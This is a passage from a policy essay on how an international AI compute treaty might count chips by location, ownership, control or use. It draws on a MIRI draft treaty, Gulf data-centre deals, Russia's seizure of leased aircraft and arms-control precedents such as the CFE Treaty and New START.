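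| Removal of chips on withdrawal | "from its territory" | Malaysia |

*Wording in the MIRI draft, applied to the example hall on the assumption that all four countries are parties.*

Overlap does no harm in the first row, because no totals are being added up. An illegal training run in the hall is also harder to hide if three or four governments each have to prevent it. MIRI's researchers want this kind of overlap in their ban on dangerous research. Their commentary gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction whose employee, in a second, operates chips in a third. The draft separately forbids funding, hosting and supervising such research, among other things, so each state is responsible for the part within its reach.

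Each party has 120 days to submit a register of "their" clusters and must update it at least every 90 days. If two parties listed the same cluster, it would be a minor problem, because the registers include locations and, where available, serial numbers, so the technical body could probably spot the overlap. A cluster missing from every register would be harder to find.

The inspection clause is narrower than its model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the commentary cites. The Convention allows inspections in a state's territory and in any other place "under the jurisdiction or control" of that state. MIRI's version leaves out those other places and requires the host country to grant access within 24 hours. This is practical, because only the host can let inspectors onto the site. But the clause does not explicitly require the United States to help inspectors enter an American company's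 data hall in Johor.

### Non-parties and chips abroad

Under the MIRI draft, only parties may "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Taken literally, this would exclude every company, since only states can be parties. But the appendix allows private owners to keep their chips, so "parties" presumably includes companies that belong to a party. The draft has no test for deciding which companies belong to a party.

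That omission matters if one of the countries connected to the example hall doesn't join. Suppose Malaysia, the United States and China join but Singapore doesn't. The chips' direct owner is a Singapore company, its parent is American, and the hall is in a country that has joined. Chip sales to "entities outside a Party State" are subject to a presumption of denial. The owner can keep buying chips for the hall if that phrase refers to the delivery address or the parent, but not if it refers to the place of incorporation. In that case, its right to keep the existing chips is also in doubt.

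Malaysia's absence from the treaty would be more serious. New chips for the hall would face a presumption of denial, but 10,000 H100e would already be there. If "jurisdiction" means territory, no party has to declare those chips. If it also covers a party's companies abroad, the United States has to get the chips into a monitored facility, but Malaysia has no duty to admit inspectors. The United States could then comply only by persuading Malaysia or by ordering the company to move the chips. The draft's enforcement article covers non-parties that work toward superintelligence, starting with sanctions and allowing sabotage or military strikes as a last resort, but the draft has no procedure for an ordinary commercial hall like this one.

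The rule for tenants is clearer. A customer from a non-party may rent chips in a party's data centre, because the monitoring there would detect forbidden training. According to the commentary, parties could ban such rentals, or even block non-parties from using AI models over the internet. Under the current draft, a lab from a non-party could rent the whole example hall for inference.

The withdrawal rule depends only on where the chips are. A withdrawing party must give 12 months' notice, and in that time remove all its covered clusters from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. If Malaysia withdrew, the American company would lose its hall in Johor. If the United States withdrew, the rule would apply to data centres in Texas but not to the American-owned hall in Johor. American companies could also have moved chips abroad before the notice, if the technical body approved each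 transfer.

MIRI's researchers also mention two ways to discourage countries from leaving an agreement. One is to deliberately separate ownership from location by putting key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner's country left. The other is for American and Chinese officials to install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Under the first, a count by location would credit the host with chips that it holds partly as a guarantee. Under the second, two governments could switch off every chip, so a count by control would need another rule to decide which country the chips count toward.

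Taiwan is a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and its status is disputed. The commentary suggests a separate arrangement, like the one under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would settle access for inspectors, but not whose register Taiwan's chips belong on.

*The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, builds on the MIRI draft and simplifies it. Its plan also bans training above a threshold and puts larger clusters into monitored data centres, which are the only ones allowed to receive new chips. How a chip is treated depends on whether it is in a monitored building, not on its owner's nationality. This is enough for a ban on large training runs, but it would not be enough for a deal in which, say, China accepted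 a limit only because the United States did too, since each side would want to know how many chips the other had.

The MIRI proposal comes closest to a national account in its suggested steps towards the full treaty. At an early stage, before any limits apply, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware they run on and "data center locations and capacities". Other countries could voluntarily report how many large data centres they have. The outline does not specify whether the American disclosure should include data centres that American companies run abroad, or the Chinese one capacity that Chinese labs rent in Malaysia.

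## Should a chip count for the country where it stands?

Location is the easiest of the four bases to check. A more ambitious argument for using it is that a host state can seize any chips on its territory, so a count of what each state could use in a crisis should go by location. The evidence shows that owners can lose their chips to a host, but it is less certain that the host could run them.

### What a location count has going for it

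A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, and the largest ones strain national power grids. At full capacity, the campus that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans for American and Emirati AI companies could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Inspectors can compare the number of chips declared at a site with its electricity supply. At roughly 945 H100e per megawatt, 10,000 H100e need about 11 megawatts, so a hall declared to hold that number but drawing 50 megawatts would need an explanation. The check is rough because newer chips do more computation per watt and ordinary servers also use power. Still, a change of owner or tenant would not show up in satellite images or electricity use at all.

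If chips count for the country where they stand, the state that is accountable for the number can also let inspectors in, look up the import records and read the electricity meter. The United States would be accountable for the example hall in Johor under an ownership count, but it could not let inspectors in.

The law also supports counting a chip for the country where it stands. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, describe territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind, and one that every state has, whatever its size. A state can also make laws about data centres abroad, but these are harder to enforce and other states may contest them. They give the example of the US Cloud Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever the data centre is. A cloud company with data centres abroad therefore has to obey both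 its host state and its home state, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues accept that the company's nationality matters as well as the data centre's location.

Host countries can make it harder to count chips by location. After Iranian attacks on the Gulf in 2026, Emirati officials began to reconsider their plan for a single large campus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The project will now probably become a network of sites across the country, and officials are considering putting some of them underground or inside mountains. They want to protect the sites from missiles, but the changes would also mean more inspections and leave less visible to satellites, though buried halls would still need power lines and give off heat.

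### Small hosts and large owners

The full Emirati campus is planned at 5 gigawatts. At 945 H100e per megawatt, it would hold about 4.7 million H100e, nearly a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Counting by location would attribute all of these chips, including those that serve American companies, to a country of around 11 million people. If the UAE's cap depended on its population or economy, foreigners' chips would exceed it many times over, and the government would have to turn away either foreign investors or its own firms.

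Hosts might mind this less than expected, because they could sell room under their caps to foreign companies or demand computing time in return. They could do so only if their caps were large enough to leave spare room, so countries would try to be counted as data-centre hubs before negotiators set the caps.

The opposite problem is that a large power could move its own chips abroad. Carbon accountants call the equivalent move leakage. At the end of 2025, the US had about 72% of the world's compute by location, or about 14.5 million H100e. If the US accepted a cap at that level, American companies could put another 4.7 million in the UAE and increase their total by a third without breaking the cap. China could do the same in Malaysia, where its labs already rent capacity.

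If every host country had its own binding cap, moving chips abroad would not raise the world total, because each chip would count against the cap of the country that received it. But a deal between two rivals is also about the balance between them, and China would hardly agree to leave American-run data halls in Abu Dhabi out of the American total. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States should expand its "aggregate compute capacity" through overseas partnerships to outscale China, and calls the Gulf the main theatre for this. It treats as part of American strength the same chips that counting by location would assign to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Arms control negotiators had similar trouble with weapons that one state stationed on an ally's territory.

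### The seizure argument

Supporters of a location count have an answer to this complaint, which is that foreign owners have a weaker hold on their chips than they think. The argument has three premises:

1. The host can take physical control of the chips.
2. The host can run the chips that it takes.
3. The chips stay useful for long enough to matter.

If all three premises are true, an account meant to measure what a state could use in a crisis should count chips by location. Even then, an account meant to show which country's labs can train the largest models in an ordinary year could count them by use.

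The argument also concerns what hosts could do, whether or not they are likely to do it. The UAE depends on American help against Iran and has no obvious reason to seize an American data centre. But a treaty may have to last through several changes of government, and a host's intentions can change before a data centre can be relocated.

### Can the host take control?

The clearest precedent comes from aviation. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were using 515 leased planes, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). Foreign leasing companies demanded them back, but in March the Russian government let the airlines keep the planes and insure them under Russian rules. *Billions up in the air*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, quotes the transport minister as saying that month, "The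 aircraft are staying here."

Location also worked against Russia, whose airlines lost some of the 515 planes to seizure abroad. They returned or bought others, which left 407. By 2025 they had settled with the foreign owners over 204 of these, so Russian airlines were still flying about 200 planes that belonged to foreign owners.

London's High Court then had to decide when and how the owners had lost their planes. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025) dealt with 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion. The owners had war-risk policies for acts of war and government, and ordinary policies for everything else. If the airlines had kept the planes for purely commercial reasons, the ordinary insurers would have had to pay. The judge decided that the loss happened on 10 March 2022, when Russian legislation banned the export of aircraft, so the war-risk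 insurers were liable.

The date is the most relevant detail for a treaty, because one piece of legislation moved the planes from the owners' usable fleet to Russia's that day, while a register of owners would have shown no change. Russia didn't need to take legal ownership or send soldiers to the airports. The insurance policies had already allowed for this. Those quoted in the High Court's full judgment list "restraint" and "detention" alongside confiscation, and they cover aircraft in the owner's possession separately from aircraft in someone else's. The court found that the owners could claim only under the cover for aircraft in someone else's possession.

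AerCap, the largest aircraft lessor, won just over $1 billion of the roughly $2 billion it wanted, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost* (2026). The judgment may not be final, because on 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal let three groups of insurers challenge it, including on whether there had been a "total loss" at all, according to *War risks insurers permission to appeal*, from the barristers' chambers 7KBW. A win for the insurers on that point will weaken the legal claim that the owners had lost the planes for good, but it won't change who was flying them.

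The dispute over who pays has also spread to other policies. In May 2026, a different judge ruled on claims under the airlines' own insurance in the High Court's *The Russian Aircraft Litigation* (2026). Corry's (2026) *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* reports that Chubb and Fidelis, which had paid AerCap, failed to recover about $340 million. In another trial, covered in Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*, reinsurers planned to argue that Russian law prevents the owners from claiming directly under the airlines' policies. Compensation is clearly possible, but an insurance claim doesn't give an owner the chips it needs this month to train a model.

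The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia is a milder example, in which the host targeted the company's decisions and left its equipment alone. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips, mostly for cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under an outside administrator, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer run it.

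But most of Nexperia's finished chips came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cuts up and packages silicon wafers from Europe. China banned the plant's exports, and carmakers around the world began to run short of chips. Local managers told the staff to ignore orders from the Netherlands. Nexperia's headquarters then stopped sending wafers to the plant. Each government controlled what stood on its own territory, but neither could make the whole company work without the other. The minister suspended the order in November, although the court's measures stayed in force.

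These cases show that a determined host can take control, but territory does not guarantee it. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare today's foreign-built AI infrastructure to oil in the 20th-century Middle East. American and British companies held exclusive land rights there under long concessions, which challenged the host states' sovereignty. Although the oil was under their soil, the host states gained control of production only by nationalising it. Yew and colleagues note that the analogy is imperfect, partly because oil is fixed in place, while a company can in principle build AI anywhere. A data-centre host therefore has more to lose by threatening seizure than an oil state did, since future chips would go elsewhere.

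### Can the host run what it takes?

The weakest premise is that a country could use the chips it seized. Russia had the pilots, fuel and maintenance to fly the planes it seized, but a seized data centre comes with passwords, encryption and software that belong to somebody who is now hostile.

*Credentials.* The US cloud company in the example hall could cancel every login within minutes, leaving Malaysia with 10,000 H100e that nobody in the building could use. But if Malaysia had physical possession, its engineers could wipe the servers, install new storage and load freely available software. Standard Nvidia servers would probably be running again within weeks, unless the company had locked the firmware (the low-level software that starts the machine). Google's own chips would be much harder to restart, because they rely on Google's software and networking, and few people outside the company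 have run them at scale. Malaysia would not get the American or Chinese customers' models if these were stored encrypted and the keys were elsewhere.

Nvidia stated in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches. If future chips let owners disable them remotely, the control this gives owners will depend heavily on the design. If the switch needs a command to stop the chip, the host can easily defeat it by cutting the outside network connection before the owner sends the command. A chip that needs a fresh authorisation every week would stop working even if the host cut the connection. The host would have plenty of time to try to tamper with the mechanism, but it would be tampering with hardware that it couldn't replace. Widespread use of expiring authorisations would therefore undermine the case for counting chips by location more than any legal protection for owners would.

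*Spare parts.* The European Union banned the supply of aircraft and parts to Russia in 2022, along with their maintenance and insurance. More than three years later, most of the disputed foreign-leased planes were still in Russia and carrying passengers, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025). In November 2026 the Russian transport ministry was proposing to let airlines keep operating these planes until the end of 2028, so it evidently expects some of them to last. An embargo on chip parts might work better, because there are few suppliers and the second-hand market is small. But a host could repair one server with parts from another, and if some servers in a data hall failed, the rest would still be usable.

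Most of the technicians in a data centre are likely to live nearby. People who can keep thousands of chips working on one training run are much rarer, and many of them work for the owner in another country. This affects training more than inference, because a host that could not run all the chips together could still split them into small groups, each serving a finished model.

A host with a capable technology sector could probably run a good part of a standard Nvidia hall after some delay, mainly for inference. It would have a much harder time with a hall of proprietary chips. This is partly guesswork, because there is no well-documented case of a state seizing a large AI data centre and restarting it against the owner's wishes.

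### How fast do seized chips lose value?

Over time, some chips break and the rest fall behind newer models. If 10% of the working chips in the example hall failed each year and Malaysia could replace none of them, about 7,300 of the 10,000 H100e would remain after three years (10,000 × 0.9³).

The bigger loss comes from falling behind as the world's stock of compute grows. The compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grows at that rate, a seized hall's share of it falls to 40% of its original level after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three, even if no chips break. Planes don't have a comparable problem, because a ten-year-old Airbus carries as many passengers as it did when new.

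None of this matters much in a crisis lasting weeks or months. But it does matter for a treaty that assigns chips to the host for five years on the theory that the host could seize them at any time, because the host would gain far more from a seizure in the first year than in the fifth.

However, the treaty might limit how many chips the world can make. If it froze production, the seized hall would keep nearly the same share of the world's stock until its chips failed. The caps that make national accounts necessary would therefore also give countries more reason to seize old chips.

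### Gaining chips and denying them

An owner can lose the use of its chips without the host gaining it. Some possible outcomes for the example hall are below.

| Event | Malaysia can use | The US company can use |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia seizes the hall and restarts 60% of it | 6,000 | 0 |
| Malaysia seizes the hall and cannot restart it | 0 | 0 |
| The company cancels all local and Chinese contracts, and Malaysia does nothing | 0 | 10,000 |
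| A missile destroys the hall | 0 | 0 |

*Usable H100e in the example hall after four possible events. The 60% is an assumption.*

In both seizures, the American company loses all 10,000 H100e on the first day, so an ownership count would be wrong from then on. A location count would overstate Malaysia's total by 4,000 H100e in one case and 10,000 in the other. The seizure argument therefore better supports leaving these chips out of the American crisis account than adding all of them to the Malaysian one. The location figure is best read as the most that Malaysia could gain.

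Whether that is a fault depends on how cautious the other parties want to be. A rival of Malaysia that feared the worst would want all 10,000 chips counted for Malaysia. It might also want them counted for the United States, in case Malaysia stayed friendly and the company kept control. A realistic forecast of what each state would have in a crisis would give each fewer than 10,000.

The attacks on Gulf data centres in March 2026 belong in the last row of the table. Iran was firing missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces, and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces had also released a video in April naming Stargate UAE, the first part of the Emirati campus, as a possible target.

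Such attacks show that a chip's location determines who can strike it. People sometimes cite them as evidence that location also determines who has the chip, but neither the UAE nor Iran gained computing power when Amazon lost some. The attacks do support discounting chips in exposed places, whichever country they are counted for. A count based on location would also need a rule for how soon the host may remove damaged chips from its total, because a host might otherwise exaggerate the damage and leave the surviving chips unrecorded.

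### Who has what in the Gulf

The Gulf arrangements are a useful test because powerful governments or companies back the host, the owner and the operator. The Emirati campus dates from President Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a consortium of American partners led by the Emirati AI company G42. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips and other technology.

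Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt, $30 billion project, is the campus's first large cluster. Its partners include the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and Japan's SoftBank. The partners said at the announcement that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December that the campus's first phase was complete, with two buildings and 200 megawatts of capacity. If filled with recent Nvidia chips, the two buildings would hold roughly 190,000 H100e.

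American export rules now let approved Emirati and American companies bring AI chips into the UAE without a licence. In July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for AI chips and servers going to the UAE government and approved companies. These include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies and their subsidiaries in the country, such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, still go through review, though officials have promised to view them favourably (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). The United States therefore has less control over each shipment than it did a year earlier, though it could bring the licences back.

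Saudi Arabia's arrangement is simpler. Its main company, Humain, belongs to the state's Public Investment Fund. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to Humain and the same number to G42, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is nearly 90,000 H100e for each company. Humain has much larger plans. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports that the company wants to build more than 6 gigawatts in the kingdom and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, despite the war.

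| Basis | Stargate UAE | Humain's approved chips, if installed at home | Amazon's data centres in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | UAE | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
| Ownership | UAE for chips that G42 owns; US for chips that an American partner owns | Saudi Arabia | US |
| Control | Disputed between the American operators and the Emirati host | Mostly Saudi Arabia, subject to American conditions | Disputed between Amazon and the Emirati host |
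| User | US for OpenAI's share; UAE for what Emirati bodies rent | Each tenant's country | Each tenant's country |

*Whose account each basis would charge for three groups of chips in the Gulf.*

Humain's chips are in the same country as their owner, so the host has no foreign owner to seize them from. The same is nearly true of any chips that G42 owns. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the Emirati state would hardly need an emergency law to get the company's help. The seizure argument matters for the American-owned chips in the UAE. An ownership count credits those chips to the United States and a location count credits them to the UAE, which might one day seize them.

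The answer also depends on who guards the chips. Stargate UAE is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and the revised plans for the campus include interceptors and electronic jamming against drones and missiles. Emirati authorities are planning these defences on Emirati land. The American troops nearby would make it riskier for the UAE to seize the chips, and the UAE's need for their protection makes a seizure less likely. But the United States would still have less protection against a seizure than if the data centre were in Texas.

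The G42 and Humain approvals of 2025 also came with what the Commerce Department called rigorous security and reporting requirements. The Middle East Institute has asked the department to publish them. They could matter a great deal to a control count, for example if they give American officials a say over who may enter the halls or which customers may rent. A location count would not need them, because an inspector could complete the UAE's entry for the two finished buildings by counting the chips there.

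## How did arms control treaties count weapons on an ally's territory?

Arms control negotiators had to deal with weapons whose owner and host were different countries long before cloud computing. During the Cold War the United States kept thousands of tanks in West Germany, and any limit on tanks in Europe had to specify whose total they counted toward. Some arms control treaties have counted weapons abroad toward the owner's total alone, and others toward the total of the owner's alliance or of the owner and host together. The last US–Russian nuclear treaty banned foreign bases for the weapons it covered, so the question mostly didn't arise.

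### One account for an empire

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total weight of five powers' battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A ship counted toward its own navy's limit wherever it was. Counting ships by port would have been useless, because a fleet can cross an ocean in a few weeks.

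The Washington Naval Treaty set a single limit for the British Empire, although it carries separate signatures for Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. Britain could therefore gain nothing by transferring a ship to Australia, which had its own navy. But the Empire's members had to divide the limit among themselves, and in 1924 Australia sank its largest warship, a battlecruiser, off Sydney as part of the Empire's reductions. If an agreement on chips counted the European Union as one party, member states would gain nothing by moving chips between them, but they would also have to divide one limit.

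Because a fleet depends on nearby bases, the United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new ones on many of their Pacific islands. In 1914 Britain had seized two battleships that its shipyards were building for the Ottoman Empire, and the treaty forbade a party at war to use ships it was building for someone else.

The comparison with chips is weakest on the question of who gives the orders. A warship's crew took orders from one government, but the example hall has an American parent company, a Singapore subsidiary and a Chinese customer, so it can't be assigned to a single country in the same way.

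### Tanks inside a zone

In November 1990, 16 NATO countries and six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which counted weapons only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The treaty was meant to end the Soviet Union's large advantage in conventional weapons by giving both alliances equal limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE*. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks in the zone.

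Counting by owner alone would have let either side mass its tanks on one border, so the treaty also set limits for smaller zones inside the large one. In the central zone (Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Benelux countries), each alliance could have up to 7,500 tanks in active units. The members of each alliance then agreed on a maximum for each country.

An American tank in an active unit in Germany therefore counted toward the American maximum of 4,006, NATO's limit of 7,500 for the central zone, and NATO's limits for each of the larger zones. It did not count toward Germany's maximum, which covered only German tanks. Germany had to agree to the stationing, but there was no separate limit on the number of tanks on German soil.

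The treaty made it difficult for a country to lower its count by reassigning equipment to another organisation. *Article III*, an analysis of the counting rule, explains that the rule covered all listed equipment in the zone, whichever organisation held it. The Soviet Union still tried to exclude more than 3,000 pieces by assigning them to coastal defence and naval infantry, but gave way in 1991 after the other parties objected.

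Some equipment was exempt, such as tanks still in the factory or awaiting export, but some exemptions had limits. A country could leave out equipment awaiting disposal only up to 1% of its holdings or 250 pieces, whichever was greater. A similar limit would suit chips in warehouses. With a 1% exemption, China could leave out about 18,000 of the 1.8 million H100e inside the country, far fewer than the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

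The zone's boundary was harder to police. Before signing the CFE Treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where they no longer counted. This mattered less than it might have, because bringing the tanks back would have taken weeks and been visible. But an owner inside a zone can use chips outside it over a cable, without ever bringing them back, so moving hardware out of the zone would undermine a regional compute treaty far more than it did the CFE Treaty.

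### Two ceilings for one tank

Alliances turned out to be a poor unit for counting weapons. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and in March 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO while the treaty still counted their tanks in the same group as Russia's. Thirty countries signed a revision that November. A White House fact sheet, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, described the revision as replacing an "obsolete bloc-to-bloc structure" with national limits.

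The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) has two kinds of ceiling. A national ceiling limits the tanks a country holds anywhere in the treaty's zone, while a territorial ceiling limits the tanks located in a country, whichever party they belong to.

| Country | National ceiling | Territorial ceiling | Room for foreign tanks if the country fills its national ceiling |
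|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Italy | 1,267 | 1,642 | 375 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 | 143 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
| United States | 1,812 | None | No territory in the zone |

*Tank ceilings for five countries in the 1999 agreement.*

An American tank in Germany would have counted toward both the US national ceiling and Germany's territorial ceiling. This double counting is deliberate and causes no error, because the two kinds of ceiling have separate totals. The national ceilings add up to 35,574 tanks, the limit for the whole zone. The territorial ceilings add up to 36,217, but they cover the same tanks.

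With the same pairing for chips, the example hall's 10,000 H100e would go on both the American national account and Malaysia's territorial account. Suppose Malaysia had a national ceiling of 50,000 H100e and a territorial ceiling of 80,000. Even if Malaysian companies used all 50,000 at home, foreign companies could still fill three halls of this size. American companies could not escape the American national ceiling by building in Johor, and Malaysia could host them without an enormous national ceiling of its own.

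A country could raise its ceiling only if another lowered its own by the same amount, and no country could add more than 150 tanks in five years without everyone's consent. This slow adjustment suited tanks because their numbers in Europe were falling. The world's stock of AI chips is growing fast, so a compute treaty would need either a schedule of rising ceilings or a limit on production.

Combat aircraft and attack helicopters had national ceilings but no territorial ones, presumably because they can fly to another country within hours. Installed chips are more like tanks, since moving a full data hall takes months, but access to them can shift to a user in another country as quickly as an aircraft can fly there, or faster.

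### Consent and temporary exceptions

The 1999 agreement also required the host's explicit consent before foreign equipment arrived and for as long as it stayed, unless international law or a UN Security Council resolution provided another basis. Clinton (1999), in a public statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, argued that this rule directly addressed the interests of Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan. Russian troops were in Moldova and parts of Georgia against those governments' wishes.

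The agreement had several exceptions to the territorial ceilings to allow for military movements. Tanks could pass through a country for up to 21 days, and peace operations under a UN or OSCE mandate did not count. For exercises and temporary deployments, a host could exceed its ceiling by 153 tanks. Some hosts, including Germany and Poland, could exceed it by 459 in exceptional circumstances. If the excess was above 153, the host and the sender had to explain it at a conference within seven days. An exercise that kept a country over its ceiling for more than 42 days became a temporary deployment. The article set no maximum length for a temporary deployment and only required a report every two months, so one could have lasted for years.

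Even a strict 42-day limit would be too long for chips. Running at 40% of its peak speed, the example hall could do about 1.4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in 42 days. That is 14 times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run, and the hall would reach that level in about three days. Once tanks leave after an exercise, the host's neighbours are as safe as before, but a model trained during an exemption would still exist after the exemption ended.

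### What became of the CFE Treaty

The 1999 agreement never entered into force because NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as Russia had promised at the signing. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007, and attempts to renegotiate it failed, according to PBS's *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws*. Russia left the treaty on 7 November 2023. Sullivan (2023) announced in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* that the United States would suspend its obligations from 7 December.

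The dispute was about consent and Russian troops and had little to do with the arithmetic of the two ceilings. The pairing of ceilings therefore did not fail in practice, but nobody has seen it work.

One clause in the agreement covered tanks that a government could no longer reach, such as those in breakaway regions. Every tank in the zone had to count against some party's national ceiling, and a party that lost control of equipment was still bound by its obligations. Smuggled chips raise the same problem. A compute treaty could keep counting them against the last party that declared them, which would give exporters a reason to look for them.

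### Keeping strategic weapons at home

New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and to 1,550 warheads on them. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, says that the arms it covers "shall not be based outside the national territory of each Party". The owner and host were therefore the same country, so counting by owner or by host gave the same result.

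A few weapons still went abroad. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that the treaty distinguished between where a weapon was "located" and where it was "based". An American bomber visiting Britain was "located" there, but the shared database still listed it as "based" at its home airfield. The United States had to report visits of more than 24 hours. Russia tests missiles at a range it leases at Leninsk in Kazakhstan. Those missiles stayed listed at the Russian base they had come from, and Russia had to report each move within five days. The lease did not make the missiles count as Kazakhstan's or make Kazakhstan a party to the treaty.

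New START also specified when a weapon began to count. A missile counted once it first left the factory, so missiles in transit were included. The equivalent for AI chips would be when they leave the packaging plants in Taiwan, although, unlike a missile, a chip often has no final buyer at that point.

The two sides lost little from a ban on foreign basing, because their missiles could reach their targets from home. A ban on placing AI chips abroad would close American halls in Johor and the Gulf or force their sale to local companies. The ban could cover only the very largest clusters, since companies can serve customers abroad from smaller ones. But it would not restrict tenants such as the Chinese lab in the example hall, which owns no chips abroad to bring home.

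New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that no binding limits on US or Russian strategic weapons remain, and that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally.

### Missiles from a shared pool

Britain's nuclear missiles are hard to count by owner because sources disagree about who owns them. British submarines carry American-made Trident missiles. The US Navy describes the arrangement as a purchase under the Polaris Sales Agreement, which was later extended to Trident. The disarmament campaign CND (2026) maintains that Britain leases rather than owns the missiles. Missiles that are not at sea stay in a shared pool in the US state of Georgia, according to the British site Reaction. There is less doubt about who controls a launch. The Wire's *Trump Factor Rekindles Debate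 Over Britain's Dependence on US Nuclear Missiles* summarises defenders of the arrangement, who point out that only the British prime minister can decide to use the weapons.

New START banned the transfer of strategic weapons to other countries but exempted existing patterns of cooperation. The United States had only one, with Britain. It had to report the transfer date and unique identifier of each missile that went to Britain or came back. It did not have to settle who owned the shared pool of missiles, because the main limits applied to deployed missiles and to launchers. A spare missile stored in Georgia counted toward neither limit, and a missile on a British submarine did not count because its launcher belonged to Britain, which was not a party to the treaty.

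This kept an old alliance out of the negotiations, but it also left Britain's deployed missiles outside any limit that Russia could rely on. A cloud company's chips are also a shared pool, but they are already running and available to any customer with a login, whereas a stored missile can't be used until someone loads it into a submarine.

A harder case arose in 1987, during negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. West Germany owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, but the United States owned their nuclear warheads and kept them in its custody. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover the missiles because their warheads were American. The United States replied that a bilateral treaty should not cover a third country's missiles. Both positions were reasonable, because the missiles and warheads were of little use without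 each other.

The negotiators never agreed on a rule for counting the German missiles. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the two superpowers had eliminated their own, and the superpowers signed the treaty that December without naming the German missiles in it. A protocol required only that the United States withdraw and destroy the parts carrying the warheads once its ally had released them. A similar problem could arise with chips that need weekly authorisation from the seller, because the host would have the hardware while the seller's country controlled the authorisation. Counting chips by who controls them would require a rule for which of these counts as control, unless one of the two countries gave way as Kohl did.

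### The wider net of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each party to destroy the chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses" and those in any place under its jurisdiction or control. Two or three countries can therefore be responsible for the same shell. A host must even report weapons on its territory that another state owns and keeps in a place under its own control, such as a foreign military base, so very few weapons can go uncovered.

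A special rule covers chemical weapons that a state left in another country after 1 January 1925 without that country's consent. The state that abandoned them must provide the money, experts and equipment to destroy them, and the host must cooperate. The main case is Japan, whose army left chemical shells in China in the Second World War. Japan puts the number at several hundred thousand, and China puts it at up to 2 million. The rule settled who pays, but Japan only began destroying the shells in 2010.

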